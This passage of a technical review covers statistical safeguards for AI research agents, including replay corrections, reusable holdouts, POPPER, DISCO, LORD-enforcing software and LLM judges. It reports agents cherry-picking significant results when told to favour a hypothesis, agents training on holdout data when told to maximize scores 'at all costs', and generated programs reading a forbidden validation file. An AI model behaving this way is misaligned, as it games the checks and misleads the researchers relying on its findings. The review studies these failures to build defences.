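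The agent's choices on subsamples must also resemble its choices on the full data. Real effects are harder to see in a smaller sample, so the agent may overlook an outcome in a subsample that it would seriously consider in the full dataset. Running more replays doesn't help with this. The theory assumes that subsamples are a small fraction of the data, and the simulations with agents used 10%. The two re-analyses used more than a third, because the datasets contained only 410 restaurants and 46 countries. The good error rates in the simulations are therefore weaker support for those two corrected p-values.

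The guarantee covers only selection by the agent. If a researcher reads the result and asks for another attempt, the replays can't reproduce that decision. The observations, or groups of observations such as countries, must also be independent, which excludes most time series.

The main drawback is that the agent has to be rerun many times. Gunsilius and colleagues used 640 replays for each simulated trial to reach the 5.1% error rate, and 3,000 for the restaurant data. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took the agent up to 157,000 times as long as running the finished code. A laboratory could do this for a few findings that it plans to follow up, but hardly for thousands of hypotheses a night. If it collected findings from many runs, it would still need to apply a procedure such as Benjamini-Hochberg to the corrected p-values.

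### Agents that showed restraint

Some agents didn't select for significance even when asked to. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis on about 90% of subsamples, whether or not the result was favourable, so its multiplier was 1.00. In 97% of replays it declined to lead with the most compelling finding. On the full data it wrote that choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence."

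The model sometimes identified the famous study, which might have made it more careful, but the multiplier was still only 1.01 after the researchers disguised the data. The same model reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so its restraint on the study data didn't carry over to them.

Newer models also seem less influenced by opinions they are told to hold. In an earlier experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou, agents told to hold views for or against immigration tended to report results that supported those views. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22 of 37 agents found a significant effect in the expected direction. No agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. But GPT-6-Luna also found significant effects in 98% of the trials where there was no real effect.

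In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question that 73 teams of human researchers had analysed. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions. They then repeated the experiment but told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

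| | Neutral instructions | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: significant estimates in favour | 19% | 26% |
| Claude Code: runs concluding "support" | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: significant estimates in favour | 23% | 25% |
| Codex: runs concluding "support" | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The instruction had little effect on the estimates, but it reversed most of Claude Code's conclusions. Under neutral instructions, an average Claude Code run produced about 50 estimates, ten of which were significant and supported the hypothesis, so there were many favourable results to select from. The agent mostly reached its new conclusions by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. Twelve of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis. Stating a belief in the prompt, without an instruction to select results, had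 no detectable effect on the estimates or the conclusions.

These findings are consistent with the high rates of false significance in the simulated trials, because an agent can produce a balanced set of estimates and still report a misleading one. Alizadeh and colleagues looked at all the estimates an agent produced, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report.

### Using a holdout more than once

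Testing each claim on holdout data that the agent didn't search avoids the need for replays. But if the agent revises a claim after the test and tries again on the same data, it is searching the holdout too.

Suppose a holdout contains 5,000 yes-or-no labels decided by coin flips, so there is no pattern to learn. An agent submits 500 sets of random guesses and learns the score of each. It switches every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote across all the sets for each label. The combined guesses will match about 60% of the holdout labels, but they would still be right only half the time on new data.

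In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* that limits what each answer reveals. The agent submits a quantity calculated on its own data, such as a model's accuracy. If the holdout gives nearly the same value, the software returns the agent's value. Otherwise it returns the holdout's value with random noise added. The same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the *ladder* for machine-learning competitions, which releases a new, rounded score only when a submission improves on the previous best.

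Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a stricter ladder that tells the agent only whether its latest model is the best so far. This makes it possible to count everything the agent could have learned. If the agent's training data and random choices are fixed, each sequence of yes and no answers leads to exactly one model. The first answer is always yes, so with at most *T* submissions, the number of sequences that could lead to the *j*-th improvement is at most

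*N*_*j* = C(*T* − 1, *j* − 1),

the number of ways to choose the positions of the other *j* − 1 yes answers.

None of these possible models depends on the holdout. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its accuracy on *n* holdout cases differs from its true accuracy by more than ε to 2exp(−2*n*ε²). Adding up this probability over all *N*_*j* models and setting the total to δ_*j* gives the *description-length bound*,

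ε_*j* = √[ln(2*N*_*j*/δ_*j*) / (2*n*)].

The margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh, given 5,000 holdout cases, 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 95% confidence overall. About 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh model, but the margin only about doubles because it depends on the logarithm of that number. If the holdout returned exact scores, each answer could take 5,001 values, and the same argument would give a margin of about 21 points.

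The bound holds only if the laboratory fixes the limits on submissions and improvements in advance. It also fails if the agent has another source of information about the holdout, such as a language model trained on the data.

### Compressing what the agent learned

Bertran and colleagues tested how much agents overfit. Claude Opus agents developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, with holdouts of at least 5,000 examples. The agents could query the holdout repeatedly, and the researchers kept a separate test set that the agents never saw.

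The agents hardly overfitted, even when the holdout returned exact scores. Limiting its answers to yes or no didn't make the final models worse on any of the eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, accuracy on the holdout and on the unseen test set differed by at most 1.9 points.

To find out why, the researchers summarized each successful strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). They gave the summary and the training data to a fresh agent, but not the holdout or the original code. In 38 of 41 cases, the agent's model matched the original or came within 5% of it. A fresh agent without a summary only matched the first attempts. A short summary can include a type of model and a few settings, but it is too short to include the peculiarities of thousands of holdout examples.

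This experiment explains the lack of overfitting but by itself provides only a weak guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 holdout cases, the description-length bound for a 32-token summary is about 20 percentage points. The bound also covers only the model built from the summary, not the original.

The agents did overfit when the researchers gave them direct access to the holdout examples and told them to maximize the score "at all costs". Many then trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the agents performed more than 10% better on the holdout than on unseen data. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce six of the other 64. Compression can therefore test for this kind of cheating, though subtler overfitting may be harder to detect.

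### Why accuracy survives a search better than significance

Choosing the best of 50 results overstates that result by roughly the same number of standard errors in both kinds of research, but the consequences differ. Suppose an agent tests 50 models on 5,000 examples, and each model's true accuracy is 90%. The standard error of each measured accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points, and if the errors are independent, the best model will look about one point better than it is. That matters little if the agent has improved accuracy by ten points.

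If the agent runs 50 independent tests of effects that don't exist, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 92%. The p-value depends on how large the estimated effect is in standard errors, so an overestimate of about two standard errors is enough to make a nonexistent effect significant. A larger sample makes these false effects smaller but doesn't lower the 92% chance of a false finding.

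In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model spend 200 rounds modifying a program that classifies forest land, and tested every change on the same holdout set of 2,000 or 10,000 examples. Under one common rule for accepting changes, 20.7% of the changes accepted on the smaller set didn't improve the program. The program still improved overall, and the holdout scores overstated its total gain of about seven points by less than half a point.

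The paper's own method, REUSE, limits the language model's feedback to which change was accepted, if any, and divides the error budget over every possible history of decisions. It made no false acceptances in 60 runs and achieved nearly the same total improvement as the best alternatives. Splitting the budget evenly over all comparisons also prevented false acceptances, but on the smaller set it gained only 2.4 points, compared with 7.0 for REUSE. REUSE probably gained more because it allocates more of its budget to early rounds, when improvements are large. With eight candidates per round, each first-round comparison has an error budget of 0.0016, about 50 times as much as under an even split. After 200 rounds and three accepted changes, the budget per comparison is about 10⁻¹⁷.

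Large samples don't prevent every kind of false claim. In *Searching for What Matters* (2026), an agent looked for causes of an outcome in simulated datasets with 1 to 10 million rows, and refined its hypotheses on the same data. Only 47% of its claims held up when the evaluators changed the supposed causes in the simulation. With so many rows, chance alone probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Claims could also fail because the agent mistook a correlation for a cause or got the effect size wrong by more than 10%.

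The counting argument behind REUSE can also protect a holdout used for hypothesis tests. Suppose an agent submits up to 50 claims, one after another, and learns only whether each one passes. If it stops at the first success, every earlier claim must have failed, so only 50 different claims could have reached the holdout. A threshold of 0.05/50, or 0.001, then keeps the chance of a false discovery at or below 5%. At that threshold, detecting a given effect with 80% power takes about 2.2 times as much data as a single test at the 5% level. If the agent may continue until it has seven successes, about 118 million different claims could have reached the holdout. The threshold then falls to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and detecting the same effect takes about 6.4 times as much data as the single test.

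## Experiments on agent systems with error control built in

Agents often correct for multiple tests unprompted, but Gunsilius and colleagues found those corrections unreliable. Several researchers have therefore moved the correction into software that surrounds the agent and reports a hypothesis only if the evidence passes a fixed rule. In tests, the rules have mostly worked, and the errors came mainly from the evidence that agents put into them.

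### POPPER: one claim, several tests

A claim such as "this gene regulates that immune signal" is too broad for a single test. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe POPPER, a system that tests such a claim's measurable implications one after another. They named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that scientists can refute hypotheses but never prove them.

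One language-model agent proposes an implication of the claim and a way to test it. A second model rates how strongly the implication follows from the claim, and the software discards tests with low ratings. Another agent then runs the analysis and returns a p-value. The software converts this to an e-value of 0.5/√*p* and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. The product must reach 10 to keep the Type I error rate at or below 10%. Three tests with p-values of 0.05 are enough, since each contributes a factor of about 2.24.

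The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every tested implication is true as well.
- The agents' training is independent of the test data, and each e-value averages at most 1 under its null, whatever the earlier data showed.
- The decision to stop depends only on the data analysed so far.

Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule. The factors in the table follow from the published p-values.

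| Round | Test | p-value | Factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70 activity correlate with that of interleukin-2 genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70 activity also change the pathway's activity? | test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 4 | Do rare variants in ZAP70 go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23 | 31 |

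The published total of 30.78 matches the arithmetic, apart from rounding, only if the failed round counts as a test with *p* = 1. Ignoring that round would give about 61. Counting failed rounds this way is sensible, because otherwise an agent could gain by declaring disappointing tests failed. If failed rounds were ignored and the agent declared every test with a p-value above 0.25 failed, each round would multiply the evidence by 1.25 on average under the null. Over five rounds, the limit on the Type I error rate would rise from 10% to about 31%.

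The second round shows how easily the first assumption fails. ZAP70 and interleukin-2 are both active mainly in T cells, so tissues with more T cells have more of both. Any other gene specific to T cells would show the same correlation, even if it had no influence on interleukin-2. Without the second round, the product would be 5.8 and the claim would not pass.

To satisfy the second assumption, the agent that designs the tests sees only the names and descriptions of the data tables. But the databases are public and well known, so a language model may have read papers that analysed them. The assumption can also fail if two rounds use the same table.

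### How often POPPER supported false claims

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 published findings from six fields, and on claims about which genes regulate two immune signals. They took 20 true gene claims per signal from a laboratory screen that had switched genes on and off. They created false claims by shuffling the columns of the data, which removes any relationship between them. The target error rate was 10%, and most runs used Claude Sonnet 3.5.

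| Version | Type I error, DiscoveryBench | Type I error, interleukin-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% | 8% | 64% | 58% |
| Without the relevance check | 13% | 34% | 61% | 90% |
| With Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31% | 26% | 74% | 80% |
| With OpenAI's o1 | 9% | 3% | 65% | 34% |
| With Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23% | 78% | 84% | 84% |

Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, supported false claims about interleukin-2 almost as often as true ones. Its runs used the same rule for combining evidence as the other runs, so the tests caused the errors.

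Even where POPPER's error rates were near 10%, many of its p-values must have been invalid or correlated. The conversion from p-values to e-values is so conservative that valid, independent p-values would push the product past 10 only about 1% of the time in three rounds, and 2% in five. POPPER ran up to three rounds on DiscoveryBench and up to five on the immune signals, with error rates of 10% and 8%. The conservative conversion kept these rates near the target despite the flawed p-values. A more powerful way of combining the same p-values could have missed the target, as Fisher's method did.

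Shuffled columns are also an easy kind of planted null. Shuffling removes the correlation between genes active in the same cells, so the test can't show whether POPPER would mistake that correlation for regulation. It also hides the effects of treating related samples as independent. A harder test would leave the data intact and use genes that had no effect in the laboratory screen.

The relevance check mattered even on shuffled data, possibly because without it agents tested properties that shuffling doesn't change, such as the average of a single column. The check is somewhat lenient. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, the language model rated 85% as strongly implied by the claim, while three of the researchers accepted 77%.

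Nine computational biologists also tested the interleukin-2 claims. Their error rate and power didn't differ significantly from POPPER's, though a comparison with so few people could have detected only a large difference. POPPER took about a tenth of the time and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests.

Huang and colleagues had o1 classify 128 runs that ended in a wrong conclusion, and checked 30 of its labels by hand. In 36% of the runs the agent had misinterpreted a p-value, and in 28% it had chosen tests that couldn't settle the claim. In another 17% it had used tests that didn't follow from the claim, and in 9% it had implemented the test incorrectly. Only one run involved a hallucination.

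POPPER controls the error for one claim at a time. At the rates it achieved for interleukin-2, a laboratory that submitted 1,000 claims, 100 of them true, would get about 58 true findings and 74 false ones. Huang and colleagues suggest passing the final e-values to e-BH to control the false discovery rate, but they didn't test this. That control requires valid e-values, and the error rates on shuffled data suggest that POPPER's often weren't valid.

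Nobody appears to have published a rerun of POPPER with newer models, but newer models still choose unsuitable tests. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 425 questions from economics, biology and medicine, each with a dataset, and compared the agents' p-values and conclusions with those of a reference analysis. In one task, a few outliers made it look as if the number of mutations in a tumour was related to the purity of the sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed the outliers, used linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery. A much smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5.4 overall after training on simulated problems with known answers. The study measured agreement with a reference analysis, so it doesn't show how often agents report effects in data that has none.

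### DISCO: patterns in the behaviour of AI models

DISCO, a Google DeepMind system by Madras and colleagues, looks for patterns in how a language or image model behaves. A typical task is to find out when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The agent can collect new data at any time by sending the model more prompts, so it never needs to test a hypothesis on the answers that suggested it.

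Madras and colleagues first ran five simpler methods, in which an agent queried a model and reported patterns on its own judgement. They re-tested each reported pattern with 100 new queries and used the resulting p-values to estimate how many patterns were false. Averaged over all tasks, the false discovery rate ranged by method from about 40% to 95%, and was highest when the model was asked to describe its own behaviour.

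They then had each method use half of its queries to find patterns and the other half to test them, and applied e-BH to the results. This brought the false discovery rate close to the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries. Some results still missed the target. For images of left- and right-handed people, the version based on self-description had an estimated false discovery rate of 29%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some hypotheses were too poorly specified to test properly.

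Part of the loss comes from fixing the number of hypotheses in advance. Suppose the query budget allows 40 hypotheses, but the agent examines 20 more closely and never gets to the rest. E-BH still sets its thresholds for 40 hypotheses, which makes them twice as high as they would be for 20.

Using the actual number of hypotheses tested is unsafe if that number depends on the results. Suppose an agent tests up to ten false hypotheses and stops as soon as one would pass at the 10% level. The first needs an e-value of 10, the second 20 and the tenth 100. The probability that one passes can reach 26%, because the agent stops when a hypothesis passes by chance, which keeps the count low.

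DISCO prevents this by giving the part of the system that chooses the next hypothesis only a rough range for each e-value during the search, for example below 0.99, from 0.99 to 50, or above 50. The system stops testing a hypothesis when its e-value reaches 50 or after three batches of queries. A true null's exact e-value within a given range therefore can't influence how many hypotheses the agent tests.

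If the agent can test at most *K* hypotheses and runs e-BH at level α, using the actual number tested, then

FDR ≤ α*E* + *KP*.

Here *P* is the probability that a true null's e-value ever reaches 50, and *E* is the highest average e-value, over one to three batches, of true nulls that have stayed below 50. With the converter 0.5/√*p*, *P* is about 0.07% and *E* is just under 1. For *K* = 40, the agent would have to run e-BH at a level of about 7.3% to guarantee a false discovery rate of at most 10%. If it tests only 20 hypotheses, a list of *k* discoveries needs e-values of about 270/*k*, compared with 400/*k* for ordinary e-BH.

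The table shows averages per run. The investigator agent, the best of the simple methods on text, queries the model adaptively and keeps a research log.

| Method | True discoveries, text | FDR, text | True discoveries, images | FDR, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
| Adaptive testing, hypothesis count fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
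| Adaptive testing, each hypothesis at the 10% level | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |

DISCO found about 60 to 70% more true patterns than the version with a fixed count. Adaptive testing accounts for some of the remaining improvement over the investigator agent, because it stops using queries on hypotheses that look unpromising. DISCO's averages also include runs of a second version, which has access to the exact e-values and has a weaker guarantee.

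Testing each hypothesis separately, with no correction for the number of tests, did about as well as DISCO, probably because most hypotheses that survived the search were true. This approach exceeded its target error rate in simulations where real patterns were rare, as they would be for an agent that searches widely. Madras and colleagues also used a guarantee that holds only if no true null reaches 50, a condition they put at about 97% probability on average.

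The re-tests also cannot show whether a pattern holds beyond the kind of prompts the agent generates. Someone who words a recipe request differently might not see the pattern, but re-tests with prompts from the same generator would confirm it every time.

### A program that enforces LORD

POPPER and DISCO rely on agents to choose or carry out tests properly. Sargsyan's software for comparing machine-learning models leaves fewer of these decisions to the agent. It runs every test itself, applies the online rule LORD and controls which data the agent's code receives. To find out exactly what the software must guarantee, Sargsyan also wrote a proof of LORD's error control in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

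The machine-checked proof for LORD covers the ratio of average false discoveries to average discoveries. It does not cover the false discovery rate, because LORD's thresholds depend on earlier discoveries, so Sargsyan relies on Javanmard and Montanari's conventional proof for that rate.

The software has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | How the software meets it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| P-values are valid | It runs a fixed permutation test on held-out data | Assumed, with support from simulations |
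| Thresholds use only past results | The program passes only past results to the function that sets the threshold | Enforced by the programming language |
| Each true null's p-value is independent of earlier decisions | Every hypothesis gets its own share of the validation data | Enforced by the program's design |
| The error budget never runs out | It calculates each threshold from LORD's formula | Proved, including for rounding errors if the budget has a small margin |

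Sargsyan found that rounding could make a threshold exceed the available budget by about 10⁻¹⁶, and proved that his settings avoid this for up to 10,000 tests. The excess would hardly matter in practice. The validity of the p-values, the only condition he had to assume, matters far more.

His own experiments show why. The software originally compared models with a *t*-test on overlapping parts of the same data, a common practice in machine learning. When there was no difference between the models, this test gave a significant result at the 5% level 37% of the time. The permutation test that replaced it did so 4.9% of the time. On a small wine dataset, the old test gave three supposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass even LORD's strict thresholds. With the permutation test on separate data, the lowest p-value was 0.125.

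In Sargsyan's simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of which were true, a fixed 5% threshold found 64% of the real effects, with a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD lowered that rate to 1.1% but found only 29% of the real effects. The fixed threshold therefore produced about 128 true findings and 90 false ones, while LORD produced about 58 true findings and usually at most one false finding. The simulation generated valid p-values directly, so it tested LORD but not an agent.

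In another experiment, Sargsyan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write optimization code, told it where the validation file was, and rewarded only accuracy on that file. He also told it to load any validation data it could find. All 99 usable programs tried to read the file, and all succeeded when only the instructions protected it. When he ran them in an environment without the file, none could read it. With ordinary instructions, no program tried to read the file. The main software doesn't use this protected environment yet, and the environment couldn't stop a model from loading a public dataset that comes with a software library.

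Giving every hypothesis its own validation data requires a lot of data. If an agent tests 2,000 hypotheses with data from 10,000 patients, each test gets five patients. Sargsyan uses a one-sided permutation test that flips the signs of paired differences. With only five pairs, this kind of test can't produce a p-value below 1/32, or about 3%, so no hypothesis could pass. On a larger simulated dataset with about 720 validation cases per hypothesis, the software found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

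The agent still writes the baseline model that each improvement has to beat. If the baseline is poor, almost any change will be a real improvement on it, and no statistical correction will detect the problem.

### Evidence-Gated Research: accepted changes shape the next proposal

Agents that improve a program usually build on the last version they accepted, so a false improvement does lasting damage. *Evidence-Gated Research* (Guo, 2026) proposes rules for when a new version may replace the old one.

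The agent first finalizes the new version. The software then collects fresh evidence in several settings chosen in advance, such as clean and noisy images, and calculates an e-value for each. The new version must improve on the old one by a minimum amount in every setting, so the software uses the smallest e-value. If the new version falls short of that improvement in any setting, the e-value for that setting averages at most 1. The smallest e-value can't exceed it, so it also averages at most 1, even if the settings are correlated. The online rule e-LOND then determines whether the new version is accepted.

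Guo tested this in a simulated search with 20 steps. The agent could change two properties of a model. Both helped on the development data, but in a second setting one helped and the other did harm.

| Rule for accepting a new version | False discovery rate | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| E-LOND, development data only | 62% | 46% |
| Average gain in both settings, no error control | 3.4% | 87% |
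| Guo's method, both settings | none false in 5,000 runs | 25% |

E-LOND worked as intended on the development data, where the accepted changes usually were improvements. They counted as false because they did not meet the goal of improving both settings. In this simulation, measuring the right thing mattered more than controlling the error rate, since using a simple average over both settings gave few false acceptances and far more power.

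That result depends on the search being short and having many real improvements to find. In a longer simulation where every proposal was worthless, Guo tested each one in both settings but didn't correct for the number of proposals. After 500 proposals, the search had accepted at least one false improvement in 99.9% of runs.

Two further experiments concern the evidence for a single proposal. In the first, observations came in groups, with a correlation of 0.95 within each group. Treating the observations as independent led to a false acceptance in 73% of trials. Treating each group as one observation reduced this to 1.3%.

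In the second, the agent compared 64 worthless versions on the data meant for the final decision, then used the same data to accept the best one. It accepted a worthless version in 3.8% of trials, compared with 0.05% when it chose the version beforehand and 0.06% when it chose the best version in the same way but tested it again on new data. The 3.8% rate is still below the 5% that the threshold allows for a single test, because taking the smallest e-value is so cautious. With a less cautious method, the same mistake could more easily push the rate above 5%.

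Guo's experiments used simple rules, not language models, to propose changes. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) reports a related test of eleven language models, using 240 simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. Over ten rounds, each model tried different ways of adjusting the estimated effect. When the models could see all the data, 9.6 to 12.5% of the final results were falsely significant, depending on the model. When they had to fix each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate was 5.4 to 7.9%. Applying those analyses to the complete data and reporting the most significant one raised the rate again, to 8.8 to 12.1%.

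These rates are much lower than the 54 to 98% in Gunsilius and colleagues' employment trials. One likely reason is that the models could change only the adjustment, while the agents in those trials could also choose the outcome and the group of people.

### Requirements for a real laboratory

All four systems had easy access to data. DISCO could query a model as often as its budget allowed, and most of the evidence for LORD and Guo's method comes from simulations or small public datasets. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that POPPER has run only on existing databases.

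New experiments would suit POPPER better in one respect, because no language model can have read about results that don't exist yet. There also needn't be very many of them. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and each experiment has 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. A real effect then typically gives a p-value of about 0.005, which POPPER converts to an e-value of 7. To report 40 discoveries with e-BH at the 10% level, the laboratory needs an e-value of 250 for each one, which takes about three such experiments per hypothesis.

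The laboratory wouldn't have to run three experiments on every hypothesis. If it drops hypotheses with an e-value below 1 after the first experiment, about 225 of the 900 false hypotheses and 95 of the 100 true ones remain. The dropped hypotheses still count towards the thousand. Making sure that each experiment tests the claim is harder. Scientists would have to review the proposed implications, and the laboratory should include genes or compounds already known to be inactive.

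DISCO's way of choosing hypotheses could spare a laboratory some experiments, but it assumes that each new result is independent of earlier ones. Results from a fixed AI model meet this assumption, but laboratory results may not, because cells change as they grow and chemicals vary between deliveries. Shared controls also break the independence that both DISCO and LORD need. If 90 compounds are compared with the same plate of untreated cells, an unusual plate shifts all 90 results together. Ordinary e-BH would still work, provided the laboratory fixes the number of hypotheses in advance and each e-value is valid.

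Sargsyan's software would need a suitable test for every type of experiment, written and checked by people who know how the laboratory collects its data. It would also need new samples for each hypothesis, including new controls. In return, the laboratory wouldn't have to trust the agent to choose the test or keep the records.

Guo's method suits a laboratory that improves a molecule or a procedure step by step. The settings could be two cell lines and a second laboratory. The unit of evidence would have to be the animal or donor, not the single cell. Testing the settings in sequence saves work because a candidate that misses the threshold in the first setting is not tested in the others. In a replay of 600 comparisons between models, sequential testing cut the number of observations by 56% without changing any decision.

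A laboratory could also adopt the record-keeping of PROMOTE, a system that tests trading rules invented by AI agents (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026, *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*). PROMOTE gives each new rule a share π of a lifetime error budget α. It freezes the rule, stores a digital fingerprint of its code and settings, and counts only later returns as evidence. It accepts the rule when the rule's e-value reaches 1/(απ). If the shares never total more than 1, the probability of ever accepting a worthless rule is at most α. A changed rule counts as new and needs its own share.

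Collecting enough evidence can take years. In simulations with 24 rules, PROMOTE detected a strong effect, worth about 14% a year before costs, in 70% of runs. The median detection took 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. PROMOTE accepted none of the rules when Benhamou and colleagues replayed real market data from 2015 to 2026. A laboratory can shorten the wait by running experiments in parallel, but each repetition has to vary whatever could make the result a fluke, such as the animals, the batch of chemicals and the day.

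## Claims that come without a statistical test

POPPER, DISCO and similar systems can control errors only when a claim leads to a p-value or an e-value. Claims such as "dying cells release this protein" and "nobody has reported this before" lead to neither, so an expert or, increasingly, a language model has to judge which ones to keep. Language models have so far been poor at this, and nobody can estimate the error rate of their judgements without testing them on similar claims whose truth is already known.

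### How much a judge's approval is worth

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and removed the results. They asked 12 language models whether the planned experiments could properly test each hypothesis. The conference's reviewers had considered 641 of the proposals sound and 458 flawed.

With an ordinary prompt, the average model accepted 92% of the sound proposals but also 74% of the flawed ones. A stricter prompt told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong. The table shows what share of the accepted proposals would be flawed in the benchmark and in a pool where only 10% are sound. The last row shows a statistical test with 80% power for comparison.

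| Filter | Flawed accepted | Sound accepted | Flawed share, benchmark | Flawed share, 10% sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 42% | 90% |
| Ordinary prompt | 74% | 92% | 37% | 88% |
| Strict prompt | 20% | 36% | 28% | 83% |
| Test at the 5% level | 5% | 80% | 4% | 36% |

With the strict prompt, the models rejected most of the flawed proposals but also almost two-thirds of the sound ones, so the accepted list improved only a little. Some labels may be an unfair test of the models, because the reviewers had seen the full papers. But when machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals using the same text the models were given, the models still accepted 65% of those the researchers considered flawed.

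A newer model also fell short of experts on a related task. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most other models were close to 50%, the rate for random guessing.

The largest comparison of this kind is Bao and colleagues' survey of 6,749 scientists. After removing careless answers, the team had 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. The ratings of three automated judges never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on a nine-point scale.

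The judges were particularly unreliable on novelty. DeepSeek-R1 gave an average novelty score of 7.3 to hypotheses from language models and 6.2 to the scientists' own. If an agent uses such a judge to check whether its ideas are new, the judge will tend to rate them as new.

Experts often disagree too. Bao and colleagues found that independent conference reviewers preferred the same paper in only 61% of pairs. A model they trained on scientists' ratings did better, correctly predicting 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would consider more novel. But the model predicts opinions, and nobody has tested whether the hypotheses are true. The scientists also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings.

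### How abstaining improves an error rate

One response to weak judges is to have several models criticize each claim and try to refute it. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with five models on biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that many conditions had no accepted claims, which left the false discovery rate undefined. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, and its false discovery rate was 75%.

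The standard definition counts an empty list as 0% false, so a system that never accepts anything gets a perfect score. Accepting only a few claims can have a similar effect. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are true. One system accepts 40 claims, 25 of them true, and has a false share of 37.5%. Another accepts only the two most obvious true claims and has a false share of 0%, but it misses the other 28.

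Abstaining can still be the right choice when the evidence is weak. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil and Serpedin, 2026) compared six models on checking scientific claims and found that accuracy varied only modestly between them, while abstention was critical for controlling errors. An evaluation should therefore also report power.

The 75% for GPT-5.4 also needs context, because a system that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test set. The same model rejected all 1,099 proposals under the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench*, so its verdicts apparently depended more on the instructions than on the claims.

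In *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, repeatedly asking a model to improve its own claims raised the false discovery rate for every model tested. One likely reason is that rewriting a claim adds no evidence but can make it more persuasive.

### Hypotheses whose truth can be looked up

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, tested judgement on claims with known answers. Their main benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, is a table of how accurately thousands of small neural networks classify images. A typical claim is that a certain change to a network helps more when one of its connections is missing. Yang and Shi counted a claim as true if the difference was at least two percentage points, in the same direction, on all three image datasets. Of the 1,740 possible claims, 198 (11%) were true.

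When Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed ten claims at a time, 79% were true. Yang and Shi compared this with a two-step method in which the model drafts 30 claims and then, in a separate call, keeps ten. They told the model to keep claims that it believed but expected other models to doubt. The two-step method raised the share of true claims to 83%.

The study's main measure also takes into account how surprising a claim is. A panel of other models estimated the probability π that each claim was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates against the table. A run's *excess truth* is

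*R* = sum of (*T* − π) over its claims,

where *T* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim that the panel gave a 30% chance therefore adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3.

| How the ten claims were chosen | Excess truth per run |
|---|---|
| Proposed directly | 1.10 |
| Random ten of the 30 drafts | 1.32 |
| Ten of the 30 drafts kept by the model | 2.87 |

Yang and Shi pre-registered the comparison with direct proposals, fixing the analysis before they collected the data. They added the comparison with random selection afterwards. Only about 0.4 of the 1.77 gain over direct proposals comes from having more true claims. The rest comes from choosing claims that the panel considered less likely.

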